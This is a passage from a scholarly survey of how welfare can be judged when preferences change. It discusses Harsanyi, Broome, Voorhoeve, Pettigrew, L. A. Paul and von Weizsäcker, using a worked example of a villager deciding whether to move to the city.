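Two observers may have different views of the psychology, in which case better evidence could bring them together. But they may also have different attitudes to risk. People with village tastes and people with city tastes both have preferences about gambles between places, but neither has preferences about gambles on which tastes to have, so here the observer relies on her own attitude to risk. Pattanaik noticed that this attitude is purely subjective, so a bold observer and a cautious one can rank social arrangements differently. Harsanyi rejected a related objection from Arrow and the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that utilities measured through gambles reflect how people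 feel about gambling, which has no moral significance.

Observers also differ in whom they can understand. Mongin and Pivato give the example of Alice, who can imagine having some of Cleopatra's features and some of Shakespeare's, but presumably not all of them, and not the same ones for both. Her comparison of the two lives would therefore rest on an incomplete understanding of each. Hammond wonders whether anyone can imagine a common range of experiences that includes both a cricket enthusiast's afternoon at a baseball game and a baseball fan's at a cricket match. Another problem is that an observer who sets aside all her own preferences seems to give up her identity, so it is unclear whose judgement remains. Rawls raised this objection against Harsanyi, although his own theory, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they are, faces a similar one.

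The puzzle about identity is less serious for the villager, who only has to imagine herself at a later age. But she lacks understanding as much as Alice does, because she has never had city tastes, and once she has them she may remember her village tastes poorly.

Matthew Adler, a legal scholar, responds to such disagreement by replacing the single common ranking with many sympathetic observers, each with extended preferences of her own. We could then accept a comparison only if all the observers agree on it. The two observers above agree on more than one might expect. Here are their scores for the four pairs:

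| | Observer who favours the city | Observer who favours the village |
|---|---|---|
| Village, with village tastes | 7 | 11.5 |
| City, with city tastes | 9 | 9 |
| Village, with city tastes | 4 | 4 |
| City, with village tastes | 3 | 1.5 |

Both observers rank a city life with village tastes last and a village life with city tastes just above it. They disagree only about which of the two contented lives comes first. So they can jointly warn the villager against moving if she is unlikely to adapt, or against returning home once she has adapted. They cannot answer her original question, which was whether a successful move would make her better off. Requiring unanimity is safe because it leaves the contested comparisons open, but adding observers cannot settle any of them and may open more.

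### Causes and objects of preference

There is an argument that properly informed observers would not disagree. People rank things differently because of causes such as their upbringing, their genes or the company they keep. Suppose we include all these causes in the options, so that instead of ranking the village and the city, people rank village life with a village upbringing and city life with a city upbringing. Everything that set people apart is now part of what they are ranking. It seems that no difference between them remains, so they should all rank the options the same way.

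In 1993 and 1994 the philosopher John Broome and the economist Serge Kolm argued over this line of thought. Broome objected that the causes of a person's preferences are not automatically among the things she has preferences about. The villager's upbringing causes her to like quiet. We can also make upbringing part of what she ranks, by asking what she thinks of a city life with a city upbringing, but her own village upbringing will still shape her answer.

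Harsanyi's notation makes the mistake easy to miss. If how a person ranks pairs depends on her own characteristics, Q, then we should write V_Q(A, R) rather than V(A, R). Moving R inside the brackets does not remove Q. We could describe the options more fully, so that they include how a person ranks pairs as well as places, but people with different histories could rank these fuller options differently too, and the problem would recur.

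Hammond suggests that one could define a person's type so that it is both a cause and an object of preference. Her type would determine how she ranks things, and types would also be among the things she ranks. This seems coherent, since a woman's love of the countryside can lead her to stay there, and she can also be glad that she has it. But Broome's point requires only that people of different types can rank the types differently, so it does not depend on keeping the two roles apart.

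Harsanyi could give a stronger reply. He describes V as a psychological law, and such a law does not depend on who applies it. If V gives the satisfaction that a person with characteristics R gets from position A, then a villager and a city dweller who know enough psychology should calculate the same number. On this reading, Q has no place in the formula and Broome's objection fails.

The drawback is that V now measures satisfaction as a state of mind. A preference is satisfied when the world is as the person wants it to be, and she may prefer a life in which she feels less satisfied. If V determines which life is better for her, welfare is once again a state of mind, as Pigou thought. Harsanyi did not want that. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* he contrasts a happiness theory of utility with a preference theory and sets out difficulties with the happiness theory, and his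 own principle of preference autonomy makes a person's wants the final test of what is good for her. When people's rankings of the pairs conflict, it is hard to see how he can both use a factual scale common to everyone and let each person's preferences decide.

### Caring which tastes one has

How often they conflict depends on how much people care about their own tastes. Voorhoeve separates a person's limited preferences, which rank situations while her tastes and values stay fixed, from her extended preferences, which also rank tastes and values. People can share one kind and differ in the other. Two gourmands may enjoy exactly the same dishes, though only one would gladly swap his palate for an ear for music. Two hedonists may both rank every combination of circumstances and tastes by the pleasure it brings, though one loves music and is bored by food while the other is the reverse. Harsanyi's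 method suits the hedonists well because they rank these combinations the same way, which the gourmands do not.

Voorhoeve thinks most people resemble the gourmands in caring which preferences they have, and are right to. Being someone's friend means enjoying her company, helping when she needs it, and being prepared to keep one's feelings for her alive. A person committed to ending poverty wants to keep wanting to end it. Someone indifferent to his own values, or who ranked them only by how easily he could satisfy them, could not be committed to any cause or person in this way. He might work hard to change his surroundings but would never try to shape himself. Voorhoeve concludes that a preference-based measure of welfare should be based on extended preferences.

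But extended preferences can also change, as Voorhoeve shows with Paul, the struggling artist. On a scale from 0 to 1, Paul now gives 1 to being a successful artist with an artist's values and 0 to being a struggling artist with a banker's values. He gives 0.8 to his present life and 0.3 to the life of a successful banker with a banker's values. If he drifted into that banker's life, he would come to regard it as the best possible and give it 1.

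We could judge each life by the extended preferences Paul would have while living it. Becoming a banker would then raise his welfare from 0.8 to 1, although he now thinks it would make him much worse off. Whatever helped him remain an artist would also count as less valuable to him than whatever turned him into a banker, so this measure gives no weight to his interest in having the values he wants. If we instead judge every life by his present extended preferences, we respect that interest, but only until he changes. If he had become a contented banker and someone offered to turn him back into an artist, we would count this as a benefit, while he would regard it as a serious loss.

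Giving Paul better information would not help, because Voorhoeve already means the preferences a person would have after ideal, fully informed deliberation. These are close to what Harsanyi in 1977 called "true preferences". Voorhoeve also assumes that nobody has coerced Paul or damaged his judgement, and that his surroundings have not unduly limited him. The artist and the banker both think clearly but disagree about what is worth having.

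The same can happen to the villager even if Harsanyi's observer has the psychology exactly right. She may accept that she would be more satisfied in the city, by 9 to 7, and still not want to become someone who no longer cares about the land her parents worked. Harsanyi could try to count her distress at losing that taste, since it is a psychological fact like any other. But the distress will be gone once she has settled in the city, so it will not lower the 9.

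This objection is weaker if her tastes matter little to her. Suppose she likes quiet but would be just as happy to like something else. Then she has no stake in keeping her present tastes, and she can choose by estimating how satisfied she would be in each place. Harsanyi's method works best for such tastes, which include most of those economists study when they study consumption. It is much less authoritative for ideals and attachments, which people often fear losing when they make a large change in their lives.

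A compromise would be to average over the preferences a person has during her life, giving more weight to those she holds for longer. Voorhoeve doubts that this avoids either problem. He imagines that Paul spends thirty years with an artist's values and then ten with a banker's. Because the artist's values have more weight, the average implies that evening classes in art appreciation would improve the banker's welfare if they revived his old taste, even though he sees no value in taking them.

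## Giving every past and future self a weight

The average that Voorhoeve criticises measures welfare, and its weights depend on how long a person keeps each set of preferences. An average can also be used to make decisions, with weights set by the person deciding. Pettigrew (2018) defends such a rule in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. He had wondered for more than ten years whether to adopt a child. While deliberating, he preferred time with his friends to time with a child, but he thought he might well prefer the reverse as a parent.

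His answer is to treat a person as a group of her selves at different times. The present self decides, but on behalf of the whole group.

### Deciding for the group

Pettigrew separates a person's local utilities, which record what she values at one time, from her decision-making utilities, which she should use when she chooses. She gets the second by averaging the first. For each option, she lists the ways things might turn out, which he calls states. A state includes what happens in the world and also what she will value at each time. If Uᵢ(s) is the utility that her self at time i gives to what happens in state s, and αᵢ(s) is that self's weight, then the value of option a is

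V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × [α₁(s)U₁(s) + … + αₙ(s)Uₙ(s)],

where the sum runs over the states, P(s | a) is the probability of s if she chooses a, and the weights in each state add up to 1. She should choose the option with the highest value.

She uses her present probabilities, because all her selves want accurate beliefs and so have no complaint against her best estimate of the facts. Her past and future selves could complain, however, if she used only her present values.

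One of Pettigrew's examples is Aneri, who can join the police or become a conservation officer. By her present values, police work is worth 3 and conservation work 5. Conservation work would leave her values as they are. Police work would lead her to value conformity more, and she would then value police work at 10. If she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of α and her future self 1 − α, joining the police is worth 3α + 10(1 − α), while conservation work is worth 5 whatever the weights. So she should join the police if α is below 5/7.

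### The villager's threshold

Suppose the villager gives her present self a weight of w and her future self the remaining 1 − w. If she stays, both selves have village tastes, and staying is worth 7w + 7(1 − w) = 7. If she moves, her present self gives city life 3 and her future self gives it 9, so moving is worth

3w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 6w.

This is more than 7 only if w is below one third, so she should move only if her future self counts more than twice as much as her present self.

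| Weight on the present self | Staying | Moving | Moving, if a city unit is worth 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | 6.3 |
| 1/6 | 7 | 8 | 5.75 |
| 1/3 | 7 | 7 | 5.2 |
| 1/2 | 7 | 6 | 4.65 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

With w = 1, she judges by her present tastes alone. With w = 0, she follows Bykvist's advice and compares the 7 with the 9. The 4 that a city dweller gives the village never counts, because if the villager stays, no self with city tastes will exist. But in Harsanyi's society of two, both people exist whatever the government decides, so all four numbers count.

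The last column shows the results if a unit of satisfaction by city tastes is worth only 0.7 of a unit by village tastes. The 9 becomes 6.3, so moving is worth 6.3 − 3.3w, which is below 7 even if the future self has all the weight. The villager therefore cannot decide from the weights alone.

She also needs a common zero. If we add 3 to both scores in the city row, moving is worth 12 − 9w, and the threshold rises from 1/3 to 5/9. In a group with fixed members, adding a constant to one member's scores raises the value of every option equally, so it changes no decision. Here it raises only the value of moving, because the city self exists only if she moves.

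### Putting the selves on one scale

Pettigrew doubts that Harsanyi's empathetic comparisons work in the cases that matter most, where an experience such as parenthood will change what someone values. He also rejects scales like Karni's, which put a person's worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. On such a scale, a man could raise the utility of his lemon ice cream by imagining ever more horrible fates, because each new worst outcome would become the 0 and everything between it and the best outcome would move up.

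Another idea is to look for something that a person values just as much after the change as before. Aneri may like chocolate ice cream exactly as much as she used to. But this means only that the ice cream adds the same amount to any life it is part of, which gives her two selves a common unit but no common zero.

In Pettigrew's own method, which he calls matching intervals, a person compares a change in her rating of something with a gap between two ratings. Suppose that by village tastes the market town is worth 6, as before, and a year in a mining camp is worth 1. Once the villager has settled in the city, she might judge that her opinion of village life has fallen by the gap she used to see between the town and the city. That gap was 3, so the village now scores 7 − 3 = 4. She might also judge that her opinion of city life has risen by the old gap between the village and the mining camp,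 which was 6, so the city now scores 3 + 6 = 9. These two judgements fix both the zero and the unit of her new scale. She only has to judge whether two differences are equal, not how intense a desire is.

This seems reasonable to ask of someone who has been through the change, provided she remembers how large the old gaps felt. But the villager must decide beforehand, so she can only estimate what she would say later. She also has little room for error, because if the 9 should be below 7, moving is the worse choice at every weight.

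### Why an average

One could also combine the selves by taking a vote or by using the median of their scores. A vote uses only the order in which each self ranks the options. Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can always satisfy three conditions that look modest. If every member prefers one option to another, the group must too. No single member may always get her way. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how its members rank those two. Pettigrew finds the third condition implausible for rankings, but he objects mainly that rankings leave out how strongly each self feels. With numbers on a common scale, a weighted average meets suitable versions of all three conditions, as long as the weights are fixed in advance and no self has all of the weight.

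Pettigrew's positive argument starts from a principle he calls minimal mutilation, which says that a compromise should be no further than necessary from the views it combines. Each set of tastes can be drawn as a point, with the village's score on one axis and the city's on the other. Village tastes are at (7, 3) and city tastes at (4, 9), and their weighted averages are the points on the straight line between them. Giving each place the higher of its two scores would produce a compromise at (7, 9). The average with a weight of 0.2 on village tastes, (4.6, 7.8), is closer to both sets of tastes. It is about 5.4 from village tastes instead of 6, and about 1.3 from city tastes instead of 3. Pettigrew relies on a theorem that for any compromise that is not a weighted average, some other compromise is closer to every set of tastes, and that this is never true of a weighted average.

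The theorem assumes that straight-line distance is the right measure of how far apart two sets of tastes are. Pettigrew derives this measure from five conditions. One requires, roughly, that if two people rank a pair of options the same way and one of them swaps her two scores, she ends up further from the other. Without this condition, we could measure distance by adding up the differences in each score. By that measure, (7, 9) is 6 from village tastes and 3 from city tastes. The two sets of tastes are 9 apart, so no point can be closer to both than (7, 9) is, and the objection to (7, 9) disappears.

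The theorem lets the villager conclude only that the value of moving lies between 3 and 9, because the weights may differ from one state to another.

The philosopher Matthias Hild also discovered a technical problem with averages of this kind. Pettigrew illustrates it with two friends, Maura and Noni, who are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which may be about the president or may be a political drama. They like different kinds of film. Each gives 3 to the kind she likes, −5 to the other kind and 0 to staying at home, and each is 75 per cent confident that the film is the kind she likes. Each therefore expects 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 from going, and if we average these figures, they should go. But if we first average their scores for each kind of film, we get (3 − 5)/2 = −1 for both kinds, and they should stay at home. The recommendation depends on how finely we describe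 the outcomes. The same problem can arise with one person's selves if they know different things at different times.

Pettigrew's remedy is to describe the outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the selves will ever care about. This is a principled place to stop, because further detail makes no difference. But someone who does not know what she will come to care about will find this advice hard to follow.

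### Experiences one cannot value in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* that this ignorance can make rational choice impossible. An experience is personally transformative if it changes what a person values, and epistemically transformative if it teaches her something she could not have learned in any other way. A scientist who has lived in a black-and-white room may know all the physics of colour and still not know what it is like to see red. For some people, becoming a parent is transformative in both ways. Someone who cannot know what parenthood will be like for her cannot know its utility, so she cannot work out which choice has the higher expected utility.

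Paul proposes choosing according to how much one values finding out what an experience is like. On this view, someone offered durian, a fruit that people tend to love or hate, should ask whether she wants to discover its taste, not whether she would enjoy it. Pettigrew objects that this ignores almost everything that matters about the outcome, much like deciding whether to have a child by considering only the moral value of doing so.

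He prefers to treat one's own future utility as one more unknown fact. Suppose that 10 per cent of parents give parenthood 10, 60 per cent give it 3 and 30 per cent give it −12. A person who has no reason to think she is unusual can use these shares as probabilities. Her expected utility from parenthood is

0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8,

so if remaining childless is worth 0 to her, she should narrowly prefer it.

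The villager can do the same. Let q be the probability that she will acquire city tastes. If she doesn't acquire them, she will still give city life 3, so the expected value of moving is q(9 − 6w) + 3(1 − q). Even if her future self has all the weight, this exceeds 7 only if q is above two thirds. If her present self has a weight of 1/6, q must be above 0.8.

Paul replies that someone who chooses by statistics about other people gives up "authentically owning the decision". Pettigrew answers that such a person uses the statistics as evidence about her own utilities and is not letting the majority tell her what to value.

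The philosopher Sarah Moss objects that such evidence is too weak to give knowledge, which she thinks a rational decision requires. The figures for all parents may differ from those for adoptive parents, or for parents with plenty of help from relatives. Pettigrew points out that a doctor who relies on trial results for a serious illness faces the same difficulty, so it is not peculiar to transformative experiences. He thinks an estimate that leaves out groups that plainly matter is unjustified, whether or not it could count as knowledge. But he also thinks a person can form a justified estimate from purely statistical evidence, and may act on it.

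That is a good reply to the claim that nobody can choose rationally in these cases, but comparing scales is still difficult in practice. Only people who have already changed can tell the villager about city life, and a nine out of ten on their scale may not be a nine on the villager's. The villager would learn more by asking them how the change in their feelings compares with gaps they noticed before they moved.

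### How much each self should count

Pettigrew thinks rationality puts very few limits on the weights. They need not be equal, for instance, because a person who had to count all her selves equally could become alienated from her own decisions. Many decision theorists say she must discount the future only in the way Strotz showed would keep her to her plans, since others could exploit her changes of mind. Pettigrew denies that being exploitable makes her irrational.

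Instead he offers considerations she may want to take into account. They all develop Parfit's idea that we should care more about the selves we are more closely connected to. A past self may have made sacrifices that benefit the present self. Two selves may share memories, beliefs or values.

These considerations could make a large difference to the villager. If all her fifty-five years in the city counted equally, five with her old tastes and fifty with city tastes, w would be 1/11 and moving would be worth about 8.5. But if shared values increase a self's weight, the selves with city tastes should count for less. Selves with village tastes would keep their weight, so the weighting favours staying. Her eventual contentment in the city would also matter less the more the city changed her.

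One objection is that this penalises the selves who would benefit from the move. However, Pettigrew thinks a person can legitimately want both to get what she now values and to be free to leave those values behind, so that she doesn't become parochial. Fixing the weights for everyone would mean deciding how much each concern matters, which he leaves to the person choosing.

### Ambitions a person has given up

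It is hardest to justify giving weight to past selves. As a boy, the philosopher Richard Hare wanted to drive trains. He asks whether he should have given that wish any weight if someone had offered him the job when he was a classical scholar about to start a doctorate. Another philosopher, Richard Brandt, thought it would be strange for people to base a decision partly on what they wanted ten years earlier.

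Pettigrew rejects one well-known counterexample to Brandt. Bill has been a proud atheist all his life, but on his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Many people feel he should not call one, which suggests that his past values still count. Pettigrew replies that Bill's values have not changed, and that he is tempted to act against them because he is afraid. If Bill had sincerely converted while he was well, we would not mind his calling the priest.

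Pettigrew finds a better counterexample in cases of sacrifice. Roshni's grandmother gave up painting and country walks to teach her, and hoped she would go to university. After her grandmother's death, Roshni is almost undecided about going, and lets that hope tip the balance. This seems reasonable. Pettigrew compares her with Blandine, who spent years preparing for a life in music, practising and studying when she would have liked to see more of her friends. Two weeks ago, she lost interest in music and decided she wanted to study physics. Her earlier studies got her the university place she now wants. He concludes that when friends invite her to join a band, she may give her past selves some weight in deciding. He also argues that someone who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices by her past selves is obliged to give their preferences some weight.

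The two cases differ because Roshni's grandmother never gave up her hope, whereas Blandine abandoned her ambition. Pettigrew replies that if we think of Blandine as a series of selves, the selves who loved music never abandoned it either, but went out of existence still loving it, as the grandmother died still hoping. This reply depends on dividing Blandine into separate selves, as in Parfit's case of the Russian nobleman. If she is instead one person who worked hard for something and then changed her mind, she seems entitled to release herself from the ambition, and the hours she spent practising give her no reason to keep it.

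The permission to count past selves is therefore more convincing than the obligation, but the permission has limited practical effect. Suppose the villager has lived in the city for years, has city tastes, and wonders whether to go home, where her village tastes would in time return. Let her past self have weight p, her present self weight w, and her future self the rest. Staying in the city is worth 3p + 9(1 − p) = 9 − 6p. Going home is worth 4w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 3w. She should go home only if p is greater than 1/3 + w/2. If w is 0.2, her past self would need a weight of more than 0.43, over twice the weight of her present self, who has to make the move.

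### Tastes that are easy to satisfy

Weights on future selves raise the opposite worry, that people could raise their total by acquiring tastes that are easy to satisfy. Pettigrew himself presses this objection against a simpler rule, which adds up how well each moment of a life satisfies the tastes held at that moment. The rule is sensible for food. Pettigrew's brother, who loathed broccoli, once said that he did not want to learn to like it because then he would end up eating it, and he hated it. But disliking broccoli now is no reason to avoid liking it later. Under the rule, however, people should also give up their deepest commitments whenever others would be easier to satisfy. Pettigrew asks what it would mean to value something if one were happy to give it up for that reason.

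His own rule gives the present self a say, which helps but does not remove the problem. Imagine a pill that would make the villager love counting pebbles. A year of counting pebbles is worth 0 by her village tastes and would be worth M by her new ones. If her present self has weight w, taking the pill is worth M(1 − w), which is more than 7 whenever M is greater than 7/(1 − w). So for any w below 1, the rule favours the pill if she would enjoy counting pebbles enough. If her two selves count equally, an M of 15 is enough. If her present self has nine tenths of the weight, M has to be above 70.

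We could put a ceiling on how satisfied anyone can be. With a ceiling of 10, taking the pill comes out worse whenever w is above 0.3. Or the villager could set different weights in different states, and give very little weight to a self who shares almost none of her values. But then she would have to give equally little to a self who had come to love medicine or justice, if that self were just as different from her. Weights based on similarity therefore don't separate changes she has reason to welcome from changes she has reason to fear.

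The worry is greater when someone else arranges the change. Supporters of nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any option, often say that a nudge is legitimate if the people nudged approve of it. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out in 2019 that people may approve only because the nudge has changed their values. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew uses his weighted sum to look for a better test. Later approval is not enough under such a sum, because the self before the nudge has a weight too. But if the nudge produced enough enthusiasm, the later self could still outweigh the earlier one, as could happen with the pill.

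## Von Weizsäcker: judging by steps of improvement

Bykvist, Harsanyi and Pettigrew all need to compare the villager's 7 for the village with the 9 she would give the city. Von Weizsäcker tries to avoid this comparison. He asks whether she could get from one life to the other through a series of changes, each of which she would welcome by the tastes she has when she makes it. If such a series leads from the village to the city and none leads back, he judges the city better for her, even though she would refuse to move there tomorrow.

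Von Weizsäcker first proved a result of this kind in 1971, for a world with only two goods. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), he recalls that many theorists thought it would fail with more goods, and that nobody followed it up. That paper extends the result to any number of goods, and a 2013 draft connects it more closely to people's resistance to change. His open-access book *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (2024) presents the theory as a way to keep judging an economy by people's own preferences while admitting that the economy shapes them.

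### How tastes follow consumption

In the 2005 model, a person consumes a basket of goods, x, which lists the amount of each good. Her tastes are a list of numbers, q, which depends on what she has consumed in the past and changes at the rate

dq/dt = Qx − αq.

Q is a table of numbers showing how strongly each good affects each taste, and α sets how quickly the influence of past consumption fades. If she keeps consuming the same basket, the two terms eventually cancel and q settles at Qx/α, the tastes adapted to x. Only consumption changes q, so the model leaves out changes of taste that come from growing older, though von Weizsäcker thinks later work could add them.

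Her utility is U(x; q). With q fixed, it ranks baskets by her preferences. But comparing utility at different values of q has no meaning in the model. We could double every number in the village row of the villager's table, or add 3 to each, without changing any of von Weizsäcker's conclusions.

When her consumption and her tastes are both changing, her utility changes at the rate

dU/dt = Σ (∂U/∂xᵢ)(dxᵢ/dt) + Σ (∂U/∂qⱼ)(dqⱼ/dt).

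The first sum is the effect of getting different goods, valued by the tastes she has at that moment. The second is the effect of having different tastes. Von Weizsäcker keeps only the first sum, because the second compares utilities across tastes. If the first sum is positive, she is getting more of what she now wants, and he calls this a rise in her real income.

On an improvement path, real income never falls and at some point rises. To make the proofs easier, von Weizsäcker also requires the last change to be a definite gain.

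Von Weizsäcker compares what a consumer has at each moment with what she had just before, never with what she will have next. Suppose her income and all prices stay the same while her tastes change. At each date she buys the basket she likes best at that date, so by her present tastes her next basket is worse than her current one. If the definition also compared these two baskets, it would count her as about to become worse off whenever she was adjusting freely to her own new tastes. He adds that the future, unlike the past, is still open and uncertain when she decides.

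Unlike judging by later tastes, this test does not support moving people back and forth between the village and the city, because the villager and the city dweller would each refuse at the time of the move.

### One comparison across tastes

Von Weizsäcker's Improvement Axiom adds the first connection between one set of tastes and another. Under the axiom, a person whose tastes are adapted to what she now consumes would rather follow an improvement path from there than keep consuming the same things, even if she knows that her tastes will change along the way. She does not need to know how they will change, and may be unable to predict even roughly what they will be in five or twenty years.

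The economists Gary Becker and Amartya Sen have instead written about meta-preferences, which rank whole sets of preferences. Von Weizsäcker objects that if these rankings are fixed, economists are again assuming fixed preferences. He thinks the Improvement Axiom is a much weaker assumption.

A series of improvements that ended where it began would be hard to accept, though. Von Weizsäcker (2012), in *Democracy, the Market, and Human Behaviour*, gives the example of a man who owns a piano and sells it for €500. Now that he has no piano, he wants one more, so he values it at €700 and buys it back for that price. Then somebody gives him €200. Each step was an improvement by the preferences he had at the time, yet he has the same piano and the same money as before. The 2013 version of the axiom therefore applies only to people who expect that improvements will never bring them back to where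 they started.

### A ranking that does not depend on tastes

According to the main theorem of the 2005 paper, if improvement paths never return to their start and some further assumptions hold, there is a function V that ranks all baskets and does not change when tastes change. V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when an improvement path leads from x to y, starting with tastes adapted to x. Von Weizsäcker calls V a quasi-utility function because it looks like the utility function of someone with fixed tastes. Economists can also use V to predict what a person will buy in the long run, once her tastes have adapted to new prices.

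Suppose a woman lives on rice and fish and has €12 a week to spend. Both cost €1 a portion, and she is used to eating 6 portions of each. Her habits affect her tastes, so that if she is used to eating r times as much fish as rice, she likes to spend √r times as much on fish as on rice. Now the price of fish falls to 50 cents. At first she still likes to spend equally on both, so she buys 6 portions of rice and 12 of fish. But once she is used to twice as much fish as rice, she likes to spend √2 ≈ 1.41 times as much on fish, so she buys still more of it. This goes on until she eats 4 portions of rice and 16 of fish. Then r = 4, so she likes to spend twice as much on fish as on rice, which she already does.

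For these habits, one can take V to be √(rice) + √(fish).

| | Rice | Fish | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price falls | 6 | 6 | 4.90 |
| First purchase after the fall | 6 | 12 | 5.91 |
| Second purchase | 5.0 | 14.1 | 5.98 |
| Long run | 4 | 16 | 6.00 |

The first new diet is better than the long-run diet by the tastes she had before the price fell, but worse by the tastes she ends up with. V also ranks the long-run diet higher, because of the steps that led her to it and not because the tastes that favour it came later. After the price fell, she could have gone on buying 6 portions of rice and 12 of fish, but each time she chose to change her diet instead, and no series of welcome changes would take her back.

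The proof of the theorem uses the same fact. If a person buys one basket when she could have afforded another, economists say she has revealed a preference for it. Suppose her long-run purchases revealed a preference for basket 1 over basket 0, for basket 2 over basket 1, and so on round to basket 0 again. Von Weizsäcker shows how to build an improvement path through all of these baskets. At each stage, she gets slightly less than her full budget while her tastes adapt, and then gets the rest, so that the last change is a clear gain. This path would end where it began, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. Her long-run purchases therefore contain no such cycle, and a standard result then supplies a utility function, V, that would produce them.

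Von Weizsäcker also derives that people respond more strongly to a price change in the long run than at first. In the example, when the price of fish halves, she at first eats twice as much fish for each portion of rice, and eventually four times as much.

### The assumptions that carry the result

Besides ruling out circles, the 2005 theorem assumes that for any given prices and tastes, there is exactly one basket the person would buy, and that she always prefers having more of every good. It also assumes that a small change in the baskets or in her tastes does not reverse a clear preference, and that if prices and income stay constant, her purchases settle on one basket, whatever her initial tastes.

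Von Weizsäcker guesses that he could weaken the assumption that more is always better. He cannot give up the assumption about small changes, and he reports that his theorem does not simply carry over to goods that come only in whole units. This seriously limits how the theorem applies to the villager, who has been choosing between a whole year in one place and a whole year in the other.

The theorem also needs the assumption that long-run purchases do not depend on initial tastes. An improvement path consists of local comparisons, so it can end at an option that is only the best of those nearby. Without the assumption, people who start with different tastes could get stuck at different options. The woman who eats rice and fish satisfies the assumption because her habits are moderate. If she had started out used to sixteen times as much fish as rice, she would still have ended up at four times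 as much.

The theorem no longer applies when habits are strong enough to make her long-run diet depend on her history. Suppose that both foods cost the same and that, when she is used to eating r times as much fish as rice, she likes to spend r² times as much on fish as on rice. If she starts with 10 per cent more fish than rice, the ratio rises from 1.1 to 1.21, 1.46, 2.14 and 4.6, and she ends up eating almost nothing but fish. If she starts with 10 per cent less, it falls from 0.9 to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43 and 0.19, and she ends up eating almost nothing but rice.

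Von Weizsäcker thinks the assumption is also likely to fail if people dislike mixtures. Someone may like living in the village and like living in the city, but dislike splitting each week between them. So the theory fits gradual changes in a household's shopping better than a change of career, faith or country, where a compromise between the old life and the new one can be worse than both.

### Adaptive tastes and circles

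The 2005 paper uses "adaptive preferences" as a name for the absence of circles. The 2013 draft instead defines tastes as adaptive if, whenever a person used to x prefers y to x, she also prefers y to x once she is used to y. For example, if a Berliner would rather live in Paris, she will still prefer Paris once she is used to living there. People with such tastes may resist change, but they do not turn against a change they wanted. Fixed tastes are a special case. Elster instead uses the term for an unconscious process by which people stop wanting what they believe they cannot have.

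Von Weizsäcker then proves two theorems. The first is that if tastes are adaptive, and some further conditions hold, no series of improvements returns to its start. The second is that if there are no such circles, and long-run purchases do not depend on initial tastes, then the ranking V exists and tastes are adaptive. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, von Weizsäcker (2014) summarises the result by saying that series of improvements are free of circles if and only if preferences are adaptive.

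The "if" depends on the further conditions, as he shows with an example of only three baskets:

| Used to | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | C |
| B | C | B | A |
| C | A | C | B |

A person's tastes can be adaptive and still lead her in a circle. For example, she may prefer B to A both when she is used to A and once she is used to B, and likewise prefer C to B and A to C. She will then willingly go from A to B to C and back to A. To exclude such cases, von Weizsäcker again assumes that baskets can vary continuously and that more is better. He also assumes that the differences between sets of tastes follow a regular pattern. With more than two goods, for example, if improvements lead from x to z by way of y, they must also lead from x to z by way of some mixture of x and z. He thinks this fits the spirit of adaptive tastes, since people who dislike change should not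 need a detour.

He gives a much simpler proof for readers willing to compare utilities across different tastes. Suppose a person always gets the most utility from a basket when she is used to it. Then each improvement raises her utility under her current tastes, and getting used to the new basket can only raise it further. Her utility keeps rising, so she cannot return to her starting point.

The villager's table satisfies this condition, since each place scores higher with someone who is used to it than with someone who is not. It still satisfies the condition if we double the village row to 14 and 6, but village life then has the higher utility. With only two options, there is no improving step in either direction that we could use to choose between these scales. Von Weizsäcker needs the options in between for much the same reason that Harsanyi's observer needed gambles across different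 tastes.

The theory gives no answer for people who always prefer what they don't have. Bykvist describes a person who prefers to be single when she is married and married when she is single. She could marry and divorce forever, and each change would be an improvement. Bykvist can still say that one of the two lives is better for her, but von Weizsäcker can't, because improvement paths lead from each life to the other.

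Von Weizsäcker thinks such people are rare. Without the gift of €200, the man with the piano is €200 poorer, and someone else has the money. Traders could make a living from people like him. The man would probably learn from his losses, and von Weizsäcker argues that over the long history of the species, people who did not learn would have been less likely to survive. He finds further support in experiments in which people value a mug more once they own it.

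Vanberg, an economist at Heidelberg, accepts that the assumption captures something important about human psychology, but he objects to another of von Weizsäcker's arguments for it. Von Weizsäcker reasons that if tastes turned against whatever people had, nobody could predict what they would do, but conduct is predictable and institutions are stable. Vanberg replies that much of conduct is not predictable and that institutions change constantly. He adds that the argument leaves out a third possibility, in which tastes are neither adaptive nor the reverse and behaviour is still fairly predictable.

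### Ten steps to the city

The following illustration is not von Weizsäcker's. Let a number between 0 and 1 be the share of the year the villager spends in the city. Suppose V rises by half the distance she moves towards the city, and she accepts a step only if the gain in V exceeds the square of the step's length. The square represents her resistance to change.

Moving to the city all at once is a step of length 1. The gain in V is 0.5 and her resistance is 1, so she refuses. But she could move in ten steps of 0.1 and wait after each one until her tastes have adapted. The gain from each step is 0.05 and her resistance is 0.01, so she accepts all ten. She would never accept a step back towards the village, because it would lower V.

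If she is used to spending a share x of the year in the city, her preferences over any other share y are given by

U(y; x) = y/2 − (y − x)².

This produces a table with the same pattern as the original one:

| | Village (y = 0) | City (y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| By village tastes (x = 0) | 0 | −0.5 |
| By city tastes (x = 1) | −1 | 0.5 |

Each place again scores higher by its residents' tastes. Now suppose that V falls by half the distance she moves towards the city. The village row becomes 0 and −1.5, and the city row becomes −1 and −0.5. Each place still scores higher by its residents' tastes, but this time the small steps lead from the city to the village. So a table of the two places isn't enough to tell which one von Weizsäcker would rank higher. We would also need to know how she would respond to spending a week, a month or a winter in the city.

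If she instead likes change for its own sake, the square counts in favour of a step. She still goes to the city in ten steps. Jumping back to the village would then lower V by 0.5, but the attraction of so large a change is worth 1, so she jumps back and can begin again.

### Getting stuck

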